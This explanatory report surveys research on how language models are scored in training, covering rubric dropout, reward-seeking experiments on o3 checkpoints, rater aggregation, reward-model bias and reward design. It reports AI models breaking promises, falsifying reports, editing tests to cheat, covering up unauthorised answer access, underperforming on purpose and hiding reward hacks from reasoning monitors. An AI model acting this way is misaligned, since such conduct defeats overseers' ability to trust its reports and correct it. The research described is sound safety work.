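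The medical gains may be partly luck, because nearly every figure comes from a single training run. The largest gain, 3 points, came from the 4-billion-parameter model, whose late average was 26.2% with half the criteria dropped and 23.2% without dropout. Yang and colleagues ran that dropout setting twice, and the other run averaged 23.1%, which is no gain. The science results are more convincing, because dropout raised the late average at all three model sizes and both dropout rates, by 2.1 to 7.0 points.

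### Why dropping criteria might help

If random weights give a policy no new reason to balance, it may seem odd that dropout helps at all. Yang and colleagues' own calculation agrees with the argument about averages. Let $d_{ik}$ be how far response $i$ is above its group's average on criterion $k$, so that its total lead is $u_i = \sum_k w_k d_{ik}$. If each criterion has a chance $f$ of being absent, the lead has

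$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\,u_i, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 d_{ik}^2$$

On average, dropout shrinks every response's lead by the same proportion, and GRPO's standardisation cancels this shrinkage. The remaining effect is noise, which is larger for some responses than others.

For example, suppose two responses each lead their group by 1 point. The first gains the point on a single criterion, while the second gains 0.1 on each of ten. If each criterion independently has an even chance of dropping out, both lead by 0.5 on average. But the first response's lead is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the second's has a standard deviation of 0.16. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows general improvement less than it slows the learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion.

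They present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. The calculation covers the scores before GRPO divides them by the group's spread. That spread also changes with which criteria are selected, so the division could account for some of the effect.

Dropout doesn't seem to work just by slowing training down. On the full rubric, the medical model trained with half the criteria dropped scored almost the same on its training questions (97.6%) as the one trained with none dropped (98.0%). The model trained without dropout also did worst on criteria that are hard to satisfy with a template. At step 600, the stronger judge accepted its answers on 31.3% of the medical criteria about taking context into account, compared with 44.0% for the model trained with half the criteria dropped.

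Dropping criteria separately is less effective because rubrics contain repeated criteria. A rubric for a question about nursemaid's elbow, a common childhood injury, had several criteria about the ages at which it occurs. Another required the exact phrase "ligament laxity", which a model could insert without explaining anything. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has an even chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight.

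Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group together, so that the whole requirement would disappear half the time. They report that the stronger judge gave scores 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than with separate dropout, depending on model size. The 2.8-point gain again comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical model, for which separate dropout did better in the earlier pair of runs, by 26.2% to 25.1%.

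Yang and colleagues also tested the opposite approach, POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria on which responses differ most. Its late medical average was 27.0%, below the 28.2% for ordinary training. They suggest that POW3R may concentrate weight on the criteria the model is learning to game. The difference is small for a single run, and their version left out some of the original method's smoothing.

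Random selection changes which criteria count, but not how the judge applies them. If GPT-4o-mini marks a template as meeting most of a rubric's criteria, that template will score well on almost any half of them. This may be why the decline continued.

A developer who can occasionally check the model with a stronger judge could more simply stop training when that judge's score peaks. Without dropout, the medical model peaked at 31.2% and the science model at 67.5%, both higher than the late averages of any dropout run. Picking the peak after the fact inflates these figures slightly, but the difference on the science questions was about 10 points.

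## Do models work out how they are scored, and act on it?

Training can shape a system that has no concept of a score. A program that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* learned to loop endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. Language models also learn from text that describes reinforcement learning, graders and benchmarks, so they can form beliefs about what will score well and write their answers accordingly.

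*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The paper comes from researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The grader may be a reward model in training, the scorer of a test or a monitor that watches a released model. Reward-seeking can vary with the task. A model might give graders little attention in conversation and a great deal when it writes code.

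### Why the difference is hard to see

Suppose a developer wants working code and the grader runs tests. One model writes working code because the user asked for it. Another, a reward-seeker, writes it because it expects the grader to run tests. Both get full marks, so training reinforces both equally. Training on a wider range of tasks won't separate them as long as the reward-seeker keeps predicting the grader correctly. When the grader rewards something the developer doesn't want, training favours the reward-seeker.

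A model's written reasoning is only partial evidence of whether it acts on how it is scored. In tests designed to draw out reward-seeking, an early and a late version of OpenAI's model o3 reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Researchers can also state the grader's preference in the prompt, but the model may then suspect a test. In one of Højmark's examples, a model sided with users against the grader's stated preference because it thought graders would reward this.

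### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training. They had a language model write thousands of documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers, that presented an invented preference as fact. They then trained the model under study to predict this text, just as models learn from ordinary writing. The documents described what graders and other parties preferred, but not how AI models behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

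If a model learned only that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and started using them, the result would be ambiguous, because the model might have concluded that users like them too. The documents therefore also described an opposite preference, held by users or OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, written into an invented European law.

The researchers trained two copies of each model and swapped the preferences in the second copy. If $f$ is a feature such as list comprehensions, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other party, they measured

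$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is the share of responses with the feature when the grader prefers it and the other party prefers its opposite. A positive gap means that the model's responses match the grader's preference more than the other party's.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, every version sided with the party it had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader when the two conflicted. They attribute this to that version's training, because the original model already favoured the grader and the training did move it towards users.

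### A promise to a supervisor

One test used checkpoints of o3, which are copies of the model that OpenAI saved at different stages of training. These came from reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. The model could finish a programming task only by using a restricted editing tool, but to get access to the tool, it had to promise a supervisor never to use it. It could then keep its promise and fail the task, or break its promise and finish.

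One set of documents stated that OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set stated that the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership demanded finishing tasks at all costs. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
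| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before this extra training, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. Once it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred it to finish the task. In a second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

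Højmark and colleagues also tested preferences with no moral content: list comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. They trained 36 copies of each of four checkpoints to cover every combination of feature, pair of parties and direction, and gave them 14 sets of coding tasks. They measured these gaps in log-odds because a share near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On that scale, a rise from 50% to 90% is as large as a rise from 90% to 98.8%.

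On average, the models sided with the grader more strongly as training went on, whichever party the grader was up against. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The shift towards the grader was clear on short Python tasks and in the promise test, but results were mixed elsewhere. On tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

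The researchers then studied two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks scored with tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, beliefs about the grader shifted the original gpt-oss-120b's use of list comprehensions by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents didn't mention the cheating methods, so both models seem to have learned something broader than a particular trick, though to very different degrees.

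This matters for combined scores because a reward-seeker can respond to criteria that never affected its training. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and co-authors used documents to teach a model about biases in reward models, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model also began to exploit biases it had only read about. They built it as a test for auditors, who had to find its hidden aim. Listing the habits that training had rewarded would not have been enough, because the same aim could produce a new habit whenever the model learned of another bias.

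### What models write about their graders

Other evidence doesn't depend on implanted beliefs. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post for OpenAI, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied what o3 wrote in its reasoning during the same kind of training. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the task as described. For example, a model might reason about whether hidden tests will check its code.

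Such reasoning became more common during training, both in difficult engineering tasks and in tests of whether the model behaves as its developers intend. In the behaviour tests, the share of responses in which the model remarked that it was probably in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had included no such tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, since metagaming rose steadily in the report-falsification test while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also searched more often for a grader that it assumed was present.

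A model that metagames may not be seeking reward, because it can think about its grader and then ignore it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found metagaming alongside both good and bad conduct, and they report that successful reward hacking stayed very rare in training during this period. Metagaming therefore shows that a model has beliefs about its grader, and the experiment with two copies tests whether such beliefs change its behaviour.

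Developers have reported similar reasoning in newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes rates of reasoning about being graded as "significant, and not always verbalized". Anthropic found that this awareness grew during training and was lower in deployment settings. Højmark and colleagues also cite a more direct test from the card, in which Anthropic weakened the model's representation of the grader by altering its internal activity. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which suggests that the representation had been helping it score well.

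*Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's response mentioned grading. Anthropic has also reported that Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and then covered this up. These findings come mostly from the companies' own measurements and are based on different tasks, so the rates can't be used to tell which developer has the larger problem.

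### Objections to the evidence

The beliefs implanted in the models in Højmark's experiments were false and sometimes absurd. One document quoted OpenAI's chief executive as saying that double quotation marks reflected the company's core values. Højmark and colleagues needed invented preferences because real ones may not conflict, and without a conflict the two kinds of model behave alike. They searched all the responses for signs that the models doubted the implanted beliefs and found no clear cases. They also argue that flaws in the documents can't explain a difference between two checkpoints that learned from the same documents.

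However, the later checkpoints might have been better at using what they had learned. All the checkpoints could answer direct questions about the documents accurately, but the late one mentioned the implanted preferences more often while it worked. On ten of the tasks, about 11% of the longest fifth of its reasoning texts mentioned them, compared with 1% for the early checkpoint. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only responses that recalled the preferences correctly. The average gap still grew, but on those ten tasks this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses. Better recall therefore seems to explain some of the increase, but the data aren't enough to determine precisely how much.

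The 87% and 9% figures also show what the model does under two extreme beliefs about the grader. In ordinary use it may have no firm belief about the grader, so the figures aren't estimates of how often it breaks promises there.

OpenAI never released these checkpoints, which had no safety training. The released o3 did have safety training, and it scored lower in *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*. Højmark and colleagues chose the unreleased versions to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning for ability. They argue that safety training may teach a reward-seeker what graders want in particular situations without making it less inclined to do what they want. Schoen and Nitishinskaya's comparison of the late checkpoint with the released o3 gives this some support, but the results differ greatly between tests.

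| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misconduct, late checkpoint | Misconduct, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |
| Pressure to falsify reports | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Incentive to underperform | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

In the report-falsification test, safety training almost eliminated the misconduct. The reasoning about graders disappeared too, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about graders or only stopped writing about them. In the underperformance test, both metagaming and misconduct increased.

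A related experiment suggests that teaching a model good rules doesn't stop it from learning to break them when later training rewards doing so. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a written set of principles, including one against gaming evaluations. They then trained it on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. It learned to cheat on new programming tasks, even when the researchers kept rewarding it for following the principles. But it still cheated less than an ordinary version of the model on short written tasks unlike the ones that had rewarded cheating, so some of the earlier training survived.

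A model might also recognise that it is in an experiment. Højmark and colleagues reduced this risk by leaving the grader's preference out of the prompt and by using innocuous features such as quotation marks. They concede that more capable models might notice that someone has altered their beliefs, and might then hide their real preferences. They had to revise the documents and training method many times to get reliable results, so finding no reward-seeking in a new model could just mean that the method had failed.

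Checking whether a model mentions being tested is not enough to tell whether it has recognised the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

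Donnelly and colleagues then trained a model to put a symbol in its answer whenever it recognised a test, but not to mention the test in its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried reliably detected this recognition from the model's internal activity. Anthropic's internal measurements may therefore miss some awareness of graders or tests.

In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), nostalgebraist makes a different objection. He uses GPT-5.6 Sol almost every day for software work and has hardly ever seen it cheat, whereas someone who saw only the worst test results would expect current models to look for ways to cheat so persistently that they were nearly useless. The essay proposes that models pursue reward mainly when a task looks as if someone will grade it.

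The essay also distinguishes flexible reward-seeking from fixed habits left by training. Claude Fable 5 has turns of phrase that some users dislike, and it may have learned them because a judge in training favoured them. It can agree that a particular user dislikes them and still keep using them. A model that was trying to please its reader would stop, so this looks more like a habit. The same distinction applies to the models described earlier in this report, since a model that has learned to write nine-token answers may have no beliefs about graders.

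One of the researchers behind both o3 studies replied that many people do see models cheat in everyday programming, and that nostalgebraist relies too heavily on personal experience. But the two sides disagree less than the tone of the exchange suggests. In the essay, nostalgebraist accepts that models adapt to what they believe graders want, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

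OpenAI's checks fit the view that context matters. Manual review confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with its coding tool Codex, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. These counts include only reasoning that the models wrote down. Nobody has yet run a controlled test that gives a model the same work with and without signs of a grader and repeats the belief experiment in each case.

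### Guessing at hidden criteria

A reward-seeking model that doesn't know how it is scored has to guess, and may guess wrongly. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe how a model could recognise a safety test but conclude that it rewards following instructions, when the right response is to refuse a dangerous instruction. In one of their tests, as training went on, o3 considered an increasingly wide range of theories about what earned reward, while its rate of misconduct ended close to where it had started.

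In the chatbot example from the start of the report, the accurate answer A scores higher when accuracy has a weight of 0.6, and the engaging answer B scores higher when the weight is 0.4. A reward-seeker that believes the weight is 0.4 will write B even if the real weight is 0.6. During training, GRPO would push the model back towards A whenever a group contained both answers. After release there may be no score to correct the mistake, so the model could keep favouring engagement even though neither the developer nor the real formula does.

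Højmark and colleagues say that any model can misjudge what its developers want, and they expect further training to reduce these mistakes. But a reward-seeker can also go wrong because it acts on false beliefs about the grader, which it can pick up from text as well as from its own scores. The experiments used about 4,600 documents for each party's preference, so they don't show that a few articles about how a company trains its models would have the same effect.

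Hidden criteria might also do some good. A reader commenting on nostalgebraist's essay suggested that when a grader is too complex to predict, a model's easiest way to score well may be to do what the user wants. This resembles Bentham's argument for keeping examination questions secret, and both are guesses about how those being tested will respond. No experiment has tested the reader's suggestion by varying how much a model knows about a real combined score.

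Telling a model how it will be scored removes the need to guess, but it also gives a reward-seeking model a clearer target. In one of Højmark's tests, the user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones. In a transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, a late o3 checkpoint ignored the user's request in order to satisfy the grader.

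## Can developers tell what their own score rewards?

Developers can tell a model how it will be scored only if they know themselves. Those who write a scoring formula by hand know its weights, though the formula may not reward what they expect. A reward model trained on comparisons learns weights that nobody chose, some of which depend on how training combines conflicting judgments from raters.

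### How disagreement between raters becomes a weight

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data, such as the rater's income or the criterion the rater was using. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise school students on college admissions. The company asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other advice, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly but badly harms the students who need the money.

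Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the usual way of training a reward model on comparisons combines raters by a voting rule called Borda count, which ranks options by how often they beat the others. With $n$ options, the Borda count of option $a$ is

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

Suppose that 80% of the chatbot's users have high incomes and 20% have low incomes, and that three kinds of advice are worth the following amounts to them. The figures are invented.

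| Advice | Value to high-income users | Value to low-income users | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pell Grant | 4 | 10 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Essay tips | 5 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| Campus visits | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 0 |

Advice about the grant has the highest average value. All students prefer it to advice about campus visits, but only low-income students, who make up 20% of users, prefer it to essay tips. The reward model therefore ranks essay tips first. A comparison records which answer someone preferred but not by how much, so a low-income student's gain of 8 points counts no more than a high-income student's gain of 1.

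Borda count can also rank an answer first when most raters prefer another. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. Y beats X 40% of the time and Z every time, so its count is 0.7. The reward model therefore puts Y first, although most raters prefer X. If the developer had left Z out of the comparisons, X would have come first. Choosing which responses to show raters can therefore change which answer the reward model scores highest, even if the developer never thinks of that choice as setting a weight.

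Raters can exploit this too. If the 60% who like X best pretended to prefer Z to Y, Y's count would fall to 0.4 and X would win.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, with every pair of responses equally likely to be compared, and a reward model that can give any response any score. Disagreement doesn't always distort the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if raters differ only through the same kind of random noise for every response, the reward model will usually rank responses by their average value. But they also prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone. The average isn't always the better target either, since it can give a few people with extreme preferences a lot of influence.

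### Looking for a hidden mixture

To detect the problem, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to predict a range of scores for each response. A wide range suggests that raters disagree about the response for reasons missing from the data. They summarise a whole data set with

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the mean scores}}{\text{variance of the mean scores} + \text{average variance within each range}}$$

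If the mean scores of different responses have a variance of 4, and the scores for each response have a variance of 1 around their mean, then $r^2$ is 0.8. Under the model, the other 20% of the variation comes from hidden context.

They tested the method on a public data set from Anthropic in which raters chose the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves has no information about which criterion the rater used. In the table, the two $r^2$ columns come from two versions of the method, one that describes each range by a mean and a variance and one that uses probabilities for a fixed set of scores. The last two columns show how often ordinary reward models preferred a harmful response to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick chatbots, and how often they agreed with raters about helpfulness.

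| Training data | $r^2$, mean and variance | $r^2$, fixed scores | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 | 25.1% | 68.2% |

In both versions, $r^2$ was lowest for the mixed data, as expected. But a value of 0.53 came from mixed data in one version and from a single criterion in the other, so it means little without a comparison. The researchers could split the data by criterion because Anthropic had recorded which criterion applied. A developer who doesn't suspect a mixture, or who has no record of what each rater was judging, can't make that comparison.

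Developers can also use the ranges as a remedy, by scoring each response near the bottom of its range. A very helpful but dangerous response will then score badly, because some raters would have rejected it. With the fixed-scores version, this cut the preference for harmful responses from 32.1% to 13.4% and left agreement on helpfulness at 66.2%. With the other version, the preference fell from 30.5% to 20.3%, and agreement on helpfulness fell by two points. These figures describe the reward models' preferences, and a chatbot trained with those models might behave differently.

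### Scoring each attribute separately

Developers can avoid some of this by asking raters about each criterion separately. Nvidia's *HelpSteer* (2023) collected ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity from about 200 people. Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), used about 1,000 raters, who scored responses from 0 to 4 on each of the same five attributes. A reward model trained on these ratings predicts a separate score for each attribute. The developer can then see whether a response scored well because it was correct or because it was long, but still has to combine the five scores into one.

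A system called ArmoRM learns how much weight to give each criterion for a given prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, first trained it on eight sets of ratings to predict scores for 19 criteria. A small second network then uses the prompt to set the weights, which can't be negative and must add up to 1. It can give safety a large weight when someone asks about explosives and a small one when someone asks about algebra. The network learns to set the weights from ten sets of pairwise comparisons, adjusting the weights until the preferred response tends to get the higher combined score.

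Most of the 19 criteria turned out to rise with verbosity, so almost any choice of weights would have rewarded long answers. ArmoRM's developers therefore subtracted a share of the verbosity score from each criterion:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

They chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the adjusted criterion was uncorrelated with verbosity in one reference data set. The correlation could return in responses unlike those in the reference set, and training tends to produce such responses.

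On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, ArmoRM scored 89.0, while the ordinary reward model it was built from scored 83.6. Keeping the criteria separate therefore didn't make the model less accurate. A developer can also read the weights for any prompt, although they change with each prompt and nobody chose them. The weights come from pairwise comparisons, so hidden disagreements between raters can still shape them.

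The ratings vary in quality. Nvidia measured how well HelpSteer2's raters agreed on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. After Nvidia and its contractor clarified the instructions and filtered the ratings, agreement rose from 0.47 to 0.79 for helpfulness and from 0.17 to 0.43 for coherence. Agreement on verbosity, which sounds easy to judge, reached only 0.55.

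Some of the improvement came from discarding ratings that disagreed. Nvidia used up to five raters per response but kept only the three who agreed most. The contractor removed people who often disagreed with the others, and Nvidia then dropped about 10% of the remaining samples because their helpfulness ratings were too far apart. The final data set left out about half of all the ratings. This filtering removes careless work, but it can also remove a minority who want something different, such as the students who need to hear about the Pell Grant. Nvidia acknowledges that raters can differ because of personal preference as well as misunderstanding.

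Separate labels don't guarantee separate judgements either. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness scores had a correlation of 0.94. Moving weight from one to the other would hardly change the ranking of responses, much as changing the weights in the Human Development Index hardly changed the ranking of countries.

### What audits of graders have found

Researchers can also test a finished grader by changing one feature of a prompt or response and seeing how the score changes. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models for bias towards agreeing with the user this way, adding a suggested answer to each question and checking whether the models still preferred the correct one. When the user suggested a wrong answer, all five sided with the user more than 24% of the time, and the two worst did so 63% and 58% of the time. The researchers tried to remove the bias by editing the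 models' internal activity, but they couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing some other loss.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compared the average scores of 64 responses that agreed with a user's misconception and 64 that corrected it. For a substantial share of prompts, the responses that agreed scored higher on average. A policy trained on those scores would learn not to correct the misconception.

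Length bias is harder to fix because longer answers are sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two corrections that Bu and colleagues tried in work from 2025: balancing the lengths of responses in the training data, and predicting length separately from quality. Both weakened the link between length and score, but the reward models became less accurate overall and failed more than twice as often on prompts where people wanted the longer response. *Reward Bias Substitution* also argues that a reward model relies on several misleading features at once, so suppressing one can push training towards another.

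A rubric can favour length without mentioning it. The same paper cites an analysis in which 90.2% of a rubric's weight was on criteria that reward a response for including something. Longer responses met more of these criteria, but length had no such link with meeting the criteria about leaving things out. To test for this kind of bias in reward models, *BiasReducer* (2026) collected 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses in which people chose the shorter or less heavily formatted one.

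The largest effect comes from using a language model as the judge. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, first had a model imitate answers written to satisfy rubrics, then used reinforcement learning to train it on science questions scored with rubrics. By step 600 of reinforcement learning, 75.2% of its responses contained phrases about the rubric or about their own correctness, length or structure. In one response that was supposed to derive a physics formula, the model wrote that the response was at least 7,000 words long and met the criteria, and the judge gave it full marks.

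The researchers then had the same judge regrade the suspicious responses, this time telling it to give no credit for such claims. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Another model, which had learned from a teacher's word-by-word guidance on its own responses, made such claims only 1.7% of the time, and its score barely moved (from 0.894 to 0.889). So more than half of the first model's score had come from something that wasn't a criterion in the rubric. The rubric's weights were visible throughout, but they couldn't have revealed this, because the fault was in how the judge applied the criteria.

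### People who write the formula themselves

Hand-written rewards have been a problem for longer, especially in robotics. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied eight checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them.

One check asks how much danger a reward function would accept. Suppose that a completed trip earns $S$ points, a crash costs $C$ points and staying parked earns nothing. Driving and parking are equally good when the chance of a crash is

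$$p = \frac{S}{S + C}$$

If a trip earns 10 points and a crash loses 100, then $p$ is 1 in 11. Driving therefore scores higher than not driving even if the car crashes on 9% of its trips, although the penalty is ten times the reward. Knox and colleagues did a similar calculation for published formulas. Even with the most cautious formula they could check this way, driving would have scored higher for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17.

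Designers often settle on such numbers by training a system on a trial reward and adjusting the reward if the result looks wrong. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed people who work on reinforcement learning. Of those who answered, 92% designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the rewards they ended up with were less than ideal.

They then watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning design a reward for a simple game. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one place and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the aim is to minimise the time it spends hungry. The participants could write a reward, train the agent, look at the result and try again.

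Many of the designers judged how good each situation was by itself and gave it points accordingly. But reinforcement learning maximises the total over time, so a sensible ranking of situations can still produce the wrong behaviour. Suppose a designer gives 1 point for each step when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 when it is only hungry and 0 when it is thirsty. An agent that stays beside the water and never eats gets 50 points in 100 steps. An agent that travels between food and water, and is satisfied for 30 steps, only hungry for 10 and thirsty for 60, gets 35. The scoring therefore favours never eating, even though the designer ranked the three situations correctly.

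Booth and colleagues also found that participants fitted their rewards to the learning method they were using. A reward that worked well could fail with a different method or different settings. Li and colleagues' results with two sizes of Qwen3 suggest that a developer who tunes weights until one model behaves well faces a similar risk with the next model.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

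If designers make such mistakes, a system might do better not to take their formula literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed this in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). Their system treats the written weights, $\tilde{w}$, as evidence about the weights the designer really wants, $w$. It also takes account of the environment the designer had in mind, $\tilde{M}$:

$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \;\propto\; P(\tilde{w} \mid w, \tilde{M})\, P(w)$$

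The first term on the right is large when following the written weights in the designer's environment would produce good results according to $w$.

The main example in *Inverse Reward Design* is a designer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, without thinking about lava. The robot later encounters lava. Because the original environment had none, the reward would have worked equally well there whether the designer hated lava or didn't mind it. The reward is therefore no evidence of the designer's view of lava, and the robot should stay unsure.

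Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step. A direct route takes 10 steps and crosses lava, and a detour takes 14. Taken literally, the reward has no penalty for lava, so the direct route scores higher, at −10 compared with −14. A cautious robot also considers the possibility that crossing lava loses 20 points. In the worst case, the direct route would then score −30, so the robot takes the detour.

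The same reasoning applies to a combined score. Suppose a company gives accuracy a weight of 0.4 after testing its chatbot on questions where the most accurate answer was also the most engaging. A weight of 0.6 would have led to the same answers, so the choice of 0.4 is almost no evidence of what the company wants when accuracy and engagement conflict, as they do for answers A and B in the example at the start of this report.

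However, inverse reward design assumes that the written reward works reasonably well in the setting it was written for, and Booth's participants could get the reward wrong even there. The calculation is also difficult, because the system has to compare the written reward with all the others the designer might have written. A robot that prepares for the worst may also avoid new things that are harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in small simulated grids, which are much simpler than a language model scored on dozens of criteria.

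### A penalty on the wrong text

Developers can choose a sensible criterion and still apply it to the wrong thing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking applied to the model's written reasoning. Google analysed the run to estimate what happens when training puts pressure on that reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by hacking less or by no longer writing about it.

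During training, the model became less likely to mention its reward hacks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that the share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. The frequency of words associated with reward hacking fell by 61%, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking rose by 26%.

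If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned 80 of them in its written reasoning, down from 89, and left 46 unmentioned, up from 11. Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have seen slightly fewer hacks even though the total had risen.

This was a small run that Google did not use for any released model. In a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept writing about hacking at roughly the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the model's silence about hacking in the first run.

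Anthropic has accidentally put similar pressure on the written reasoning of models it did release. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that let the grader see the written reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 unnoticed. A separate error of the same kind had affected fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6. One of Redwood's researchers thinks Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, but doubts that these accidents are the main cause.

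Redwood Research suggests that someone could have caught the larger error by reading 100 random examples of exactly what the grader received. If 8% of examples are faulty, the chance that a sample of 100 includes none of them is about 1 in 4,000. If 0.01% are faulty, that chance is about 99%. Developers could look for rarer errors automatically by changing only the reasoning in a response and checking whether the score changes. They can run this test without a theory of what the score should reward, as long as they can list what shouldn't affect it.

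### Published values and unpublished weights

Outsiders now know a good deal about how some companies want their models to behave, but much less about the scores used in training. Anthropic publishes a long constitution for Claude, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI named several of its reward signals but not their weights. Meta disclosed that it trained Llama 2 on more than a million comparisons. For Llama 3, according to the HelpSteer2 paper, it gave only a combined total of 10 million samples for two stages of training. DeepSeek's formula for R1 and Nvidia's public ratings are more informative, but neither company has published a statement of values as detailed as Anthropic's.

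A statement of values can't substitute for the weights given to each criterion. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Claude's constitution into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving needlessly harsh feedback. They asked three open models to rank responses using the constitution as a guide, and worked out which weights best reproduced the rankings. They used 89 of the criteria, because many of the others rarely applied to their test questions.

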